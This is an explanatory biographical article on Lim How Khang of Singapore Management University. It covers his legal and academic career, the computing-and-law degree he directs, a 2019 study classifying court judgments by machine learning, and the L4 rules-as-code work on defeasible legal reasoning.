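# Lim How Khang: Career and Work in Law and Computing

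## Education, public legal service and posts at SMU

Lim How Khang (林浩康) is Assistant Professor of Law and Computer Science (Practice) at Singapore Management University (SMU), where he holds a joint appointment in the law and computing schools. He trained first as a computer scientist and then as a lawyer. He worked for Singapore's Supreme Court and then for the country's public prosecutor before becoming an academic in 2019. His main field is computational law, the study of how computers can represent and process legal rules and reasoning. One branch, rules as code, involves writing legal rules in a formal language that a computer can execute and check. For example, if a rule granting a licence to anyone over 21 without a criminal record is written as code, a computer can work out whether an applicant qualifies and whether the rule conflicts with another in the same statute.

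Two official documents set out his career: a CV dated 1 February 2022 on the website of Singapore Management University's law school, and the 2026 version of the university's *Faculty Profile* of him. Their accounts of his degrees and public service match. The CV gives years for some of his posts, while the profile gives none. In the four years between them, he went from directing one research centre to sitting on the core team of another.

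### Degrees

Lim earned a Bachelor of Computer Science and then a Master of Information Technology (Minor Thesis) at Monash University in Australia. The master's title indicates that it included a short research thesis. He then earned a Bachelor of Laws with first-class honours at the National University of Singapore. He is an Advocate and Solicitor, the title of a lawyer admitted to practise in Singapore.

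Neither the CV nor the profile gives graduation years. The CV shows that Lim studied computing before law, and he had presumably finished his law degree by 2009, when his legal career began.

Singapore Management University's *Research Report 2019* lists the main qualifications of the law school's teaching staff, and only Lim's include any in computing. Most of the others have a first degree in law and a postgraduate law degree from abroad.

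### The Supreme Court and the Attorney-General's Chambers

Lim started in 2009 as a Justices' Law Clerk at the Supreme Court. These clerks are junior lawyers who research the law for judges and help them prepare cases. Lim clerked for the Chief Justice, Judges of Appeal and High Court judges. In 2010, while still clerking, he also served as an Assistant Registrar, a judicial officer who deals with procedural applications, many of them before trial.

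He then moved to the Attorney-General's Chambers, where he led prosecutions for serious crimes as a Deputy Public Prosecutor in the Criminal Justice Division. Singapore's Attorney-General is both the government's chief legal adviser and the Public Prosecutor, and Deputy Public Prosecutors conduct criminal cases on his authority. The CV does not include dates for this post or the names of any cases.

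His last government job was Deputy Director of the Legal Technology and Innovation Office, which his CV again lists without dates. The office was formed in July 2017, according to *Singapore to Launch Automated Litigation Work Platform For Prosecutors* (2019), a trade-press report in Artificial Lawyer of a speech by Attorney-General Lucien Wong at the opening of the legal year. Lim joined SMU in 2019, so he was Deputy Director for at most two and a half years.

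Wong said the office had grown a good deal over the previous year. It employed full-time technologists and practising lawyers who could code, and they were piloting artificial intelligence and other tools for the Chambers' legal work. The main project he announced was the Intelligent Workspace, a platform for prosecutors. It would give each prosecutor a personal dashboard for monitoring work, with automatic deadline reminders. Prosecutors would be able to search several databases of precedents at once, and the system would generate statistics and analysis automatically. The Chambers were also exploring text analytics, software that sorts and searches documents, to review large collections of evidence.

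It is hard to tell how much of this was Lim's work. His CV, which is his own account, says he "spearheaded several technology and automation projects" for the Chambers but doesn't identify them. Artificial Lawyer mentions no member of the office by name. A lawyer with two computing degrees fits Wong's description of the staff very well, and as Deputy Director Lim may well have contributed to the Intelligent Workspace, but that is a guess. The Chambers kept building their own software after he left. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the Attorney-General explained in January 2026 that his office had developed tools for a wide range of tasks instead of using commercial products. One of these tools, CaseEdge, summarises judgments.

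### Appointment at SMU

Lim joined SMU as Assistant Professor of Law and Information Systems (Practice). The *Research Report 2019* gives him that title, as does The Global Legal Post, a news outlet for the legal profession, in its report that he would head SMU's new Centre for Computational Law. By February 2022 he was "Assistant Professor of Law and Computer Science (Practice)", the title his CV uses for the whole period from 2019 to the present. SMU has published no date for the change. It may have followed the renaming of the computing school, which was the School of Information Systems in 2019 and the School of Computing and Information Systems by June 2021.

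"(Practice)" marks an academic track separate from the tenure track, generally meant for people who come to a university from professional work. Singapore Management University's *SMU Yong Pung How School of Law Yearbook 2024*, which lists staff as of October 2025, counts five practice-track members and 43 tenure-track members in a faculty of 53. It gives Lim the same title he held in 2026.

### The BSc (Computing and Law)

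Lim has been director of SMU's Bachelor of Science (Computing & Law) since 2019, according to his CV, and SMU still listed him as director in 2026. He has held this post longer than any other at SMU except his professorship.

Singapore Management University announced the degree on 21 February 2019 in a media release, *SMU launches new degree programmes in Computer Science and Computing & Law* (2019). The computing and law schools would teach it jointly and take their first students in August 2020. SMU argued that businesses had gone from using information technology only to automate the back office to building whole business models on it, and that the people who did so needed to know how the law protects inventions and which regulations apply to them. It also expected software to support lawyers in core tasks and perhaps replace them in some, such as reviewing documents or estimating the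 outcome of a case from past judgments. SMU quoted Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who had said at the opening of the legal year, where Wong described the Intelligent Workspace, that law schools might have to offer more than an education in law.

In May 2019, in remarks that SMU reproduced, the communications minister, S Iswaran, said that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the state agency for the digital industry, had worked with SMU to introduce the degree. The media release does not mention Lim, but in an interview that Singapore Management University (2021) republished, The Straits Times reported that he "helped to set up" the course. Two schools and the government agency created the degree, and Lim seems to have been one of the people who built it. He has run it since before its first students arrived.

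In the interview he argued that conventional training does not fully prepare lawyers or programmers for questions about technology that involve privacy, false news or intellectual property. His example was the dispute, in public and in parliament, over what the authorities could do with the data of people who used TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing programme during the Covid-19 pandemic. He said that when he taught technology to law students and law to computing students, he could not go into depth with either group because they lacked basic training in the other subject. A joint degree would address this by giving students a grounding in both.

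Jonathan Lim, a 22-year-old in the first cohort, told the newspaper that his friends and family had raised the usual worry about such degrees, that students learn too little of each subject. He did not feel short-changed and thought his technical training was as good as a specialist's, though he had finished only one year of four.

Students need at least 36 courses to graduate, according to Singapore Management University's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the programme. These are 18 compulsory courses and eight electives in computing and law, seven courses from SMU's general core curriculum, and three of the student's choice. SMU's *About the Curriculum* adds that the compulsory part includes a project, and that the general part includes calculus, computational thinking and an internship. In 2021 the modules were split evenly between the two faculties, and the course began with subjects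 where they overlap most, such as intellectual property. In February 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Education recorded in *Bachelor of Science (Computing and Law)* that the degree takes four years of full-time study and leads directly to honours.

The degree does not by itself qualify graduates as lawyers. Iswaran had spoken of a new generation of lawyers, and the 2019 release referred to "IT and legal professionals", but Jonathan Lim said in 2021 that he would not be able to qualify as a lawyer. On its current pages, SMU speaks of producing IT professionals who can bridge the two fields, in jobs such as compliance auditor, technology risk analyst and legal knowledge engineer, who turns legal knowledge into a form that software can use. Graduates who want to practise law and meet the entry requirements can go on to SMU's Juris Doctor, a law degree for people who already have a degree in another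 subject, on a fast track that adds two years.

SMU planned to admit 30 to 50 students to the programme in 2020, but the first cohort had 21 students at the end of its first year. At that point, SMU hoped for at least 45 new students a year. In July 2024, Singapore Management University (2024) reported that 18 people had graduated in the first batch, out of 2,307 bachelor's graduates that year. There is no record of whether the other three transferred, left or took longer to finish. Eighteen graduates are too few to show whether employers want the combination of law and computing, and SMU's list of firms that hire its computing graduates does not separate this degree from the others.

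### From the Centre for Computational Law to the Centre for Digital Law

Lim was also the first director of SMU's Centre for Computational Law, which used National Research Foundation money to work on a programming language for statutes and contracts. The CV gives no dates for the directorship, but The Global Legal Post named him as the centre's head when SMU announced it, and the *Research Report 2019* lists him as director of what was then the law school's newest research centre. The centre's *Bridging computer science and law* still described him as Centre Director in 2023, in a notice of a public talk on generative AI that he gave with Wong Meng Weng, the principal investigator of the centre's research programme. In July of that year the centre held its first Computational Law Conference, a three-day meeting at SMU. Sudrajat and Chun reported that it drew people from companies, government,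 regulators and universities.

By 2026 the profile described him as having "previously led" the centre, which SMU had merged with the Centre for AI and Data Governance, another unit of the law school, to form the SMU Centre for Digital Law. The date of the merger is uncertain, but 2024 or 2025 would fit two sources. The older centre's website credits the "CCLAW team" (the centre's abbreviation) with a workshop tied to a 2024 conference, and the law school's 2024–2025 yearbook lists three research centres, including the new one but not the old one. The new centre's website lists a September 2023 event as its own, but it may have inherited the event from one of its predecessors.

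The Centre for Digital Law has three research clusters, on the digital economy, digital society and digital government. Lim's kind of work fits most naturally in the Computational Law & LegalTech Lab, which spans all three. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Research Clusters* describes the lab as the place for technical collaboration with the computing school, industry and government. Jason Grant Allen, an associate professor of law, directs the centre, and Liu Han-Wei is his deputy. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Core Team* lists Lim by his professorial title alone, without a position in the centre or any mention of the lab. His only directorship at SMU in 2026 is of the undergraduate degree.

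## Sorting Singapore court judgments by machine learning, 2019

Lim's February 2022 CV lists one peer-reviewed conference paper, *Legal Area Classification* (Soh, Lim and Chai, 2019). The paper compares programs that assign judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court to areas of law, such as tort or insolvency. This is text classification, in which a program is trained on labelled documents so that it can label new ones. The study used 6,227 judgments, a small collection for machine learning, though many were very long.

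The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on legal language processing held in Minneapolis on 7 June 2019. The first author, Jerrold Soh, was then a law lecturer at SMU, according to his CV (SMU, 2026).

Lim moved from the Attorney-General's Chambers to SMU that same year. The printed paper gives no affiliation for him, only a Gmail address. In SMU's research repository, a duplicate record of Soh, Lim and Chai's *Legal topic classification* lists Lim under the university and the third author, Ian Ernst Chai, under the Attorney-General's Chambers. SMU may have used the post Lim held by the time it made the record. His CV also calls the paper "Legal Topic Classification", perhaps an earlier title.

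### The judgments and their labels

Most of the judgments already had labels on the first page, so the researchers did not have to label them. Each label runs from a broad area to a narrow question. One of the paper's examples starts at "tort", narrows to negligence and then to the duty of care, and ends with whether an occupier owes that duty to people who enter lawfully. A judgment can have several labels, so a classifier could assign it to more than one area.

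Soh and colleagues started with 6,839 judgments as PDF files. They dropped 611 that had no labels and one that their software failed to read properly. They also cut the block of case information at the top of each file, which includes the case number, the date and the names of the lawyers.

Some labels had spelling mistakes, and others used different names for the same area of law, such as "tax" and "revenue law". After merging these, the researchers had 51 areas. They kept the 30 most common and put the rest under "others", which left 31 categories.

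Some of the merging required legal judgement. The researchers put contempt of court under criminal law, injunctions under damages, and probate under family law, and acknowledged that these choices were partly subjective. They knew of no standard scheme for classifying Singapore law by area, so they based theirs on the Singapore Academy of Law's subject tree, which they could not reprint because of copyright.

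They trained each method on 588 judgments, then on 2,795, and then on 5,599, to see how much labelled data it needed. None of these training sets included the remaining 628 judgments.

### How the classifiers worked

The simplest method, used as a baseline, was a keyword count. For each area, the researchers collected the words in its name and the narrower labels found under it in the training judgments. The program assigned a judgment to the area if these terms appeared at least 25 times. Lower thresholds gave worse results, and a threshold of 35 was only slightly better.

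Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together. The study used latent semantic analysis, which first weights each word in a judgment, giving more weight to words that are frequent there but rare in the whole collection. This produces a large table with a row for each judgment and a column for each word. Singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra, then compresses the table so that 100 or 250 numbers represent each judgment, one for each "topic". A separate linear classifier for each area of law then learns which combinations of topics indicate that area.

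No one specifies the topics in advance, but many of them closely matched areas of law. One had "matrimonial", "husband", "wife" and "maintenance" among its top words, and another had "drug", "diamorphine" and "heroin". Others were muddled, including one that combined arbitration with rape. A muddled topic can still be useful because the classifier weighs it together with all the others.

Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The researchers used a published set called GloVe. One of their models averaged the numbers for all the words in a judgment, which discards word order. Another, a convolutional neural network, passed filters over the text three words at a time, so it could pick up short phrases. These models took in up to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each judgment.

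The newest methods in 2019 were pretrained language models. Developers train such a model to predict words in general text, and others can then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples. The study used two, BERT and ULMFiT. For ULMFiT, the researchers took a model trained on Wikipedia articles, trained it further to predict the text of the judgments, and then trained it to assign the labels. They trained BERT to assign the labels without first training it further on the text of the judgments.

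### The score and the results

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judgment can have several labels and some areas are much more common than others. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the labels assigned that are right) with recall (the share of the correct labels that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 test judgments concern criminal law, and a program assigns that label to 100 judgments, 90 of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. Suppose also that ten judgments concern banking, and the program assigns that label to five, three of them correctly. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4.

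Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for each area, here 0.65. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before calculating the score, which gives about 0.87 because criminal law supplies most of the cases. A program that handles common areas well and rare ones badly therefore scores much higher on micro-F1.

The highest macro-F1 in the study was 63.2%. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), a later paper on testing language models on legal tasks, cites this figure. It also mentions an earlier French study that reached an F1 of 90%, but the French researchers had more than 126,000 cases and only eight areas of law. The Singapore task had about a twentieth of the data and almost four times as many labels, so the gap is weak evidence of which methods were better.

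With 588 training judgments, two of the models had a lower macro-F1 than the keyword count. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where Soh and colleagues wrote that all the approaches "performed well with as little as a few hundred judgments". Their conclusion is narrower. A lawyer could set up a keyword count in an afternoon, so a trained model that does worse isn't performing well in any useful sense, at least on the rarer areas of law.

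The trouble probably lay in those areas. The 588 judgments would provide about 19 examples of each of the 31 labels if every judgment had one label and all labels were equally common. But the labels were very uneven, so some areas must have had far fewer. The researchers tried to compensate by making errors on rare labels count for more during training, but this added no new examples.

The figure of 588 also leaves out part of ULMFiT's training. Before training it on any labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of all 6,227 judgments, including those kept for testing. This did not reveal the test judgments' labels, and a court or publisher would often have plenty of unlabelled judgments to use in the same way. But the result is weaker than if the model had learned the task from a few hundred judgments alone.

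A few hundred labelled judgments were enough for some methods, but not all, to beat keyword counting. According to the abstract, the newest methods needed more work to suit the legal domain.

### Why long judgments were a problem

BERT could process only 512 tokens at a time, about a page of text. Some Singapore judgments run to 100 pages, according to GovInsider's *From hours to minutes*, an article about a later legal research tool.

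The limit comes from BERT's self-attention, which compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of 512 tokens needs about 262,000 comparisons, and one of 5,000 tokens needs 25 million. ULMFiT processes a text in order and has no such fixed limit, but the researchers could use only up to 5,000 tokens per judgment to fit the training data in memory.

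This matters for judgments because judges generally begin with the parties and the background, and leave the legal analysis until later. If a model is given only the first page, the text may describe a dispute between two companies over a building project without showing whether the case depended on contract, arbitration or civil procedure.

Later research suggests that the loss may be smaller than it sounds. Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, sorted long political and legislative texts into 21 policy topics. One of their models, Longformer, can take in 4,096 tokens, but cutting its input to 512 made no significant difference. Cabrera-Diego (2025), in *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, sorted documents about arbitration into 18 types, such as contracts and witness statements, using passages of at most 128 tokens from random places in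 each document. The typical F1 score, weighted by how common each type was, was 0.898 with up to 62 passages per document and 0.871 with 20.

A small part of a document is apparently often enough to show its general subject or type. Neither result establishes how much the missing pages hurt BERT in the 2019 study, since telling a treaty from a witness statement is easier than telling contract from restitution. Both of those studies also used more training data, and Sebők and colleagues had about 150,000 texts in each training set. The shortage of labelled examples quite possibly hurt BERT more than the missing pages did.

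### What has changed since 2019

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Current language models can process a whole judgment, and a user can describe the task in words instead of training a classifier. *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model* (2024) is an early example from the United Kingdom, where judgments have no subject labels. The researchers gave a model the full text of each case and a list of legal topics, told it to choose one, and had it check its own answer.

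*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, published in November 2026, shows that labelled examples still help with classification, using tasks from 24 earlier papers. A prompt alone could replace the original classifier on about a quarter of the test sets. Where it fell short, this was usually because a label's name did not convey a convention the human labellers had followed. With 500 labelled examples, the researchers closed most of the gap without training the model, by improving their questions to it and adjusting its scores. Training an open language model on the same examples closed almost all of the gap.

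The Singapore labels have this kind of hidden convention. A model can't infer from the words "family law" that the label covers probate, or from "damages" that it covers injunctions. It could learn such conventions from a few hundred examples, so the 2019 claim is more plausible for today's models than for those in the study. However, the same researchers found that training keeps its advantage when there are many labels, and the Singapore set has a fair number, 31.

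The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Singapore Academy of Law developed GPT-Legal, a language model for Singapore law that now writes subject labels as part of its case summaries. According to IMDA's *Legal research to become more efficient with new large language model* (2024), it would summarise more than 15,000 judgments, giving the facts, holdings and catchwords, which are subject labels much like those in the 2019 data. Until then, only judgments published in the law reports had such summaries. LawNet, the research service that hosts the summaries, lists 15,454 written by AI and publishes only those that score above 90% on its measure of factual consistency. That score covers the summary as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the catchwords are right.

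Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) took on a harder problem in *SG-LegalCite*. They collected 8,523 Supreme Court judgments from 2000 to 2025 and tested whether a program could find the precedent that a judge had cited. They also sorted the judgments into 34 practice areas, but only to describe the collection, and did not report how accurate the sorting was. Criminal law was the largest area, at 20.7%.

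Their main experiment gives some idea of how much knowing the legal area helps someone find a precedent. The program had to pick the cited case out of 1,000 candidates. Given only a short summary of the facts, the best model, SaulLM-7B, ranked the right case first 5.9% of the time. Adding a subject tag such as "Damages" raised this to 8.8%, and adding the legal principle for which the judge had cited the case raised it to 24.4%. The tags helped far less than the principle, even though they were much finer than the 31 areas used in 2019.

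A lawyer at the start of a case may not know the legal principle. Lee and colleagues had a language model guess it from the facts in 50 cases. The right precedent then ranked first in seven cases, compared with five using the facts alone and 18 using the principle from the actual judgment. These counts measure the retrieval of precedents, so they cannot be compared with the F1 scores of 2019. A language model also produced the principles in the dataset, and legal experts rated the quality of a sample of them at 3.22 out of 5 on average.

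Soh has continued to work on data about Singapore's courts. In November 2025 he launched the Singapore Open Legal Informatics Database, a free collection of statistics on the legal system. Language models will extract some of its data. In *Embracing data-driven law*, a 2026 article for SMU, he told Chong that access to data had been "a recurrent bottleneck" throughout his career. Soh and Dirk Hartung, another SMU law academic, make up most of the database's project team. SMU's *Empirical Evaluation of Latest Generation Language Models for Anonymisation* describes another project, in which the two are testing whether language models can safely remove personal details from court records. SMU does not name Lim as a member of either project.

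## Writing legal rules that a computer can check, from 2020

Lim's other main technical paper, from 2022, is about legal rules rather than judgments. A statute often states a general rule in one place and an exception in another, and a program that applies the statute has to determine which one takes precedence. Lim and three colleagues worked out how to translate such rules into logic so that software can find contradictions in them. They did this at SMU's Centre for Computational Law, as part of a research programme on a programming language for law.

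### The research programme and L4

On 11 March 2020, Singapore Management University (2020) announced a S$15 million grant from the National Research Foundation for a five-year Research Programme in Computational Law. The law school would lead the programme with help from the computing school, and its centre would open in April. The first task was to design a language for writing statutes and contracts that computers could execute. The university hoped that industry would adopt the language, and that this would make legal services more efficient and widen access to justice.

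Wong Meng Weng led the research as principal investigator, and Alexis Chun was industry director. The two had founded Legalese, a legal technology start-up that planned to build commercial products on the programme's open-source results (Legalese, 2020). Lim ran the centre that housed the research. His CV also lists him as a co-investigator on the grant, though SMU's announcement names Lau Kwan Ho and Jerrold Soh in that role.

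*An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues, 2021) described the plan for the language, L4. Someone would encode a set of rules once, and software would then use that encoding to answer questions from the public, check the rules for consistency, draw diagrams of them or restate them in plain English. Researchers had already applied the basic idea in 1986, when they published a version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a logic programming language. The SMU team wanted L4 to stay close to the wording of the law, including its cross-references and the phrases that rank one rule above another.

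### "Despite" and "subject to"

In *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law*, Lim, Mahajan, Strecker and Wong (2022) studied "despite" and "subject to", which lawyers often use to signal that a rule is defeasible, meaning that it holds unless another rule overrides it. The four names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what.

Their real-life example was rule 34 of the Professional Conduct Council's *Legal Profession (Professional Conduct) Rules 2015*, which governs the executive appointments that Singapore lawyers may accept. Paragraph (1) forbids appointments associated with several kinds of business, including those that detract from the dignity of the profession (item (a)) and those that materially interfere with the lawyer's main occupation of practising law (item (b)). Paragraph (5) makes an exception for locum solicitors, who stand in temporarily for other lawyers.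 The exception applies "Despite paragraph (1)(b), but subject to paragraph (1)(a) and (c) to (f)".

Suppose a restaurant company offers a locum solicitor a directorship that would leave her little time for legal work, and she satisfies the other conditions of the exception. Paragraph (1)(b) forbids her to accept, but paragraph (5) allows it. The word "despite" gives paragraph (5) priority, so she may take the post. If the business also detracts from the dignity of the profession, paragraph (1)(a) forbids the appointment too, and she must refuse because paragraph (5) is subject to paragraph (1)(a).

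"Subject to" limits the rule that contains it, while "despite" limits another rule, whose text may not mention the limit. A lawyer who read only paragraph (1)(b), for example, would not learn that locum solicitors have an exception. This is convenient for drafters, who can add an exception without changing the general rule, but a program has to check all the other rules before it can interpret one.

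Jason Morris, who also worked at the centre, had already encoded rule 34. In *Constraint answer set programming as a tool to improve legislative drafting*, Morris (2021) presented encoding as a way to improve laws during drafting. His annotated code, *Rules as Code Demonstration in SWISH and s(CASP)*, contains a reworded paragraph (1)(b), in which the test is whether the appointment interferes with the lawyer's practice, rather than whether the business does, as in the official text. His wording makes more sense, since a restaurant company does not usually disrupt a lawyer's practice until she agrees to help run it.

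### Three speed limits

Lim and colleagues explained their method with three invented rules:

- **Workday rule:** a car may drive at up to 90 km/h on a workday.
- **Highway rule:** a car may drive at up to 130 km/h on a highway.
- **Sports-car rule:** a sports car may drive at up to 320 km/h on a highway.

L4 lets people writing a set of rules state a property that the rules should have. Here the property was that the same car, on the same day and road, never has two different speed limits. The L4 system can test this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas, including ones about numbers, can all be true together. It gives the solver the rules and the denial of the property. If these can't all be true, the property is proved. If they can, the solver produces a counterexample. With just the workday and highway rules, it found a car on a highway on a workday, whose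 limit could be 90 or 130.

The researchers then ranked the rules. The highway rule would apply despite the workday rule. The sports-car rule would apply despite the highway rule, but subject to the workday rule. Each choice looks reasonable by itself.

The system first rewrites every "despite" as "subject to", since "A despite B" means the same as "B subject to A". The workday rule is then subject to the highway rule, the highway rule to the sports-car rule, and the sports-car rule to the workday rule. For a sports car on a highway on a workday, all three rules apply and each is subject to another. The system must process every rule after the rules that override it. Because the priorities form a circle, no such order exists, and the system reports a failure.

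Lim and colleagues fixed this by making the highway rule subject to the workday rule, instead of the other way round. They could also have broken the circle by letting the sports-car rule override the workday rule, but then sports cars could drive at 320 on a workday. Someone with authority over the rules has to decide how to break a circle that the software finds.

After the repair, the system can process the workday rule first, then the sports-car rule and then the highway rule. It adds to each rule the negated conditions of the rules that override it:

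- **Workday rule:** if car and workday, then 90.
- **Sports-car rule:** if sports car and highway, and not (car and workday), then 320.
- **Highway rule:** if car and highway, and not (car and workday), and not (sports car and highway and not (car and workday)), then 130.

L4 treats every sports car as a car, so on a workday the condition "car and workday" is true of any car. This blocks the other two rules and leaves a limit of 90, even on a highway. On any other day, a sports car on a highway has a limit of 320, because the sports-car rule applies and blocks the highway rule. Any other car on a highway has a limit of 130.

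These results come from the full conditions. The paper also prints simplified versions, which seem to have lost some negations. Read literally, the simplified sports-car rule would allow 320 only on workdays. The same four authors presented a shorter version of the paper, *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law with Answer Set Programming*, at a workshop in August 2022, and it supports the reading given here. They ran the example with a different kind of solver and got 90 for a sports car on a highway on a workday, 320 when the workday was left out, and 130 for an ordinary car.

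Another useful test is whether the rules set a speed limit for every vehicle on every road on every day. The three rules would fail it, because they set no limit for a car on an ordinary road on a holiday, or for a truck anywhere.

### Why every conclusion needs a rule behind it

Even after the repair, the solver can't prove that a car has only one speed limit. The rules state when the limit is 90, 130 or 320, but they don't rule out further limits. In ordinary logic, a car on a workday might have a limit of 90 and also one of 50, even though no rule sets a limit of 50. A human reader assumes that the only limits are those in the rules, but this assumption has to be stated explicitly for the solver.

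Lim and colleagues supplied it with what they called an inversion formula, which the system can generate from the rules. For the speed limits it amounts to this:

The limit can only be 90, 320 or 130. It is 90 only if the workday rule's conditions hold, 320 only if the sports-car rule's conditions hold, and 130 only if the highway rule's conditions hold.

A limit of 50 now contradicts the formula, because no rule supports it. After the rewriting, no two of the three sets of conditions can hold at the same time, so the solver can prove that there is never more than one limit. If no rule leads to a conclusion, the inversion formula for that conclusion makes it false.

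A new rule adds another alternative to the formula, so the solver may no longer be able to prove something it could prove before, just as an amendment changes the law. The assumption is also risky because the encoding may be incomplete. If a second statute sets a limit of 50 near schools and nobody has encoded it, the system will treat that limit as nonexistent.

The formula is also weaker than the principle it approximates. If one rule derives A from B and another derives B from A, the formula lets both be true with no outside support. Lim and colleagues accepted this approximation because the exact principle needs a more powerful logic, which is unwieldy for fully automatic provers. They wanted automatic proofs because they didn't expect L4's users to guide a prover by hand.

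### Bob's two cars

The other half of the paper uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that computes the sets of conclusions consistent with given rules and facts. It treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so it needs no inversion formulas. It can also return more than one answer, as in an example about a rich man named Bob:

1. Bob has to buy a Rolls-Royce if he is wealthy.
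2. He has to buy a Mercedes if he is wealthy.
3. His spending limit for cars is $2 million if he is wealthy.
4. The limit is $10 million if he is extremely wealthy.

Each car costs less than $2 million, but the two together cost more. Rules 1 and 2 are both subject to rule 3, and rule 4 overrides rule 3. The only fact is that Bob is wealthy.

The program finds two valid outcomes. Bob must keep within $2 million in both, but he must buy the Rolls-Royce in one and the Mercedes in the other. If the duty to buy the Rolls-Royce stands, he cannot also buy the Mercedes within the spending limit, so rule 3 defeats rule 2. The same reasoning works with the cars swapped, so the two duties cannot both stand. At least one must stand, because the limit only prevents Bob from buying one car if he must buy the other. The rules do not favour either car, and the program leaves the choice open.

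If Bob is extremely wealthy, rule 4 removes the $2 million limit and he must buy both cars. The researchers also defined a stronger form of "subject to", under which the overriding rule prevails whether or not the two rules conflict. When they made rule 1 subject to rule 3 in this sense, only the Mercedes was left.

According to the workshop paper, answer set programming suits a decision about one case with incomplete facts. If nobody has told the program that a car is a sports car, it assumes the car isn't one and never returns 320. An SMT solver would consider both possibilities, and a person might have to find out which was true. But the solver is better for testing the rules themselves, because a contradiction matters even if the situation that triggers it hasn't come up yet.

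The two approaches sometimes give different results for "despite". In an appendix, Lim and colleagues added a fifth rule, which overrides rule 4 and lets Bob spend up to $20 million if he owns a company. If Bob is extremely wealthy and owns a company, rule 4 still removes the $2 million limit in the answer set version, even though rule 5 has overridden rule 4. The rewriting used for the speed limits would restore the $2 million limit, because under that method an overridden rule cannot override another, so Bob would have limits of both $2 million and $20 million. A statute could reasonably mean either, so anyone encoding one would need to know which reading the software uses.

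### What the researchers had built by 2022

Lim and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work was unfinished. They described two ways to encode priorities for an SMT solver but implemented only the one that adds negated conditions. The other, which blocks a rule when an overriding rule has produced its conclusion, would have required much deeper changes to the rules. They proved that the two methods give matching results, so the missing implementation matters less. They also wrote the answer set programs by hand, without an automatic translation from L4.

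L4 also had no direct way to express obligations and permissions. The encoding of rule 34 treated "may accept" and "must not accept" as ordinary labels and had to specify that they contradicted each other. L4 could not reason about time either, so it could not handle many contract terms, such as a duty to pay within seven days.

There was no empirical evaluation. The examples of speed limits and Bob's cars show that the method works on a handful of rules, but not how long it takes to encode a real statute, how many mistakes people make, or whether a solver can handle the result. The team was encoding real laws, including Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, to find out. By December 2022, according to *The home of the L4 DSL*, the project's guide for its programmers, L4 could export rules for answer set programming in an early release. Most exports for formal verification (proving properties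 of the rules mathematically) were still in progress, under evaluation or planned.

### L4 and rules as code by 2026

L4 is still in development, and Legalese now publishes its documentation and offers paid services around it. The current code dates from November 2024 and is in the SMU centre's account on GitHub, a site for sharing software. People wrote L4 in a spreadsheet in 2022 and can now use a web page or a standard code editor. The language is free under an open-source licence, according to Legalese's *L4 documentation*.

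L4 can now express obligations and deadlines. Gorissen (2026) gives the example of a lease in *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, an article for Legalese. The rule names the tenant, the duty to pay rent and the seven-day deadline. It also states that the lease continues if the tenant pays, and that the landlord may issue a notice of breach if not.

The treatment of exceptions has become simpler. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions* explains how to write "A UNLESS B", which means "A and not B". This has the same logical form as the negated conditions of 2022, but a person now writes the exception into the rule, whereas the earlier system derived it from the priorities. According to the documentation, L4 "does not infer priorities between rules". To encode rule 34 this way, someone would have to notice the "despite" in paragraph (5) and add an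 exception to paragraph (1)(b). The code is easier to follow as a result, but the language won't by itself catch a cross-reference that the person misses.

Automatic checking for contradictions and gaps, the main purpose of the SMT work, was not yet a standard feature in April 2026. Gorissen (2026), in *From Vibes to Verification*, listed it among the capabilities "in active development". The project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms as *L4 with IDE*, reports a government pilot in which formal verification found clauses that both required and prohibited the same action, and work for insurers that uncovered ambiguous payout formulas. These are the kinds of fault that the work in the 2022 paper was meant to find, but the description names neither the agency nor the insurers, so outsiders can't check the claims. L4's following among programmers was small, with 21 stars (a kind of bookmark)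 on GitHub in early 2026.

The biggest change is that language models can now draft L4 code. L4's earlier *Conceptual FAQ* mentioned this only as a future possibility. In the current tool, the user pastes in a policy and enters the question the rule should answer, and a model writes the code. A type checker, which tests whether the parts of a rule fit together, then reports errors such as a misspelt name, and the model corrects them.

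A model could write the same rule in Python, a common programming language, but Gorissen argues that a special language is still needed because most of the effort has shifted from drafting to checking. Someone responsible for a regulation has to confirm that the code matches it, and a lawyer can't do that in Python. The argument is reasonable, though Gorissen has a product to sell. It also depends on lawyers being able to read L4 well enough to spot mistakes, and he offers no test of that.

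In its instructions, Legalese warns that a rule can pass the type checker and still be wrong, and that tests written by the model rely on the model's own reading of the text. One of its examples is a late fee of 5% that a company waives for "first-time late payments". The model drafts the rule and then lists its assumptions: "first-time" means the first ever, not the first this year; days are calendar days; and the 5% applies to the balance on the due date. The original sentence doesn't settle any of these points, so the company has to decide them.

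Other researchers are pairing language models with the kind of solver used in the 2022 paper. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system in which language models interpret statutes and an SMT solver checks the reasoning. Despite its similar name, L4L is a separate project by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Griffith University in Australia.

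## Teaching and writing on technology for lawyers, 2019 to 2026

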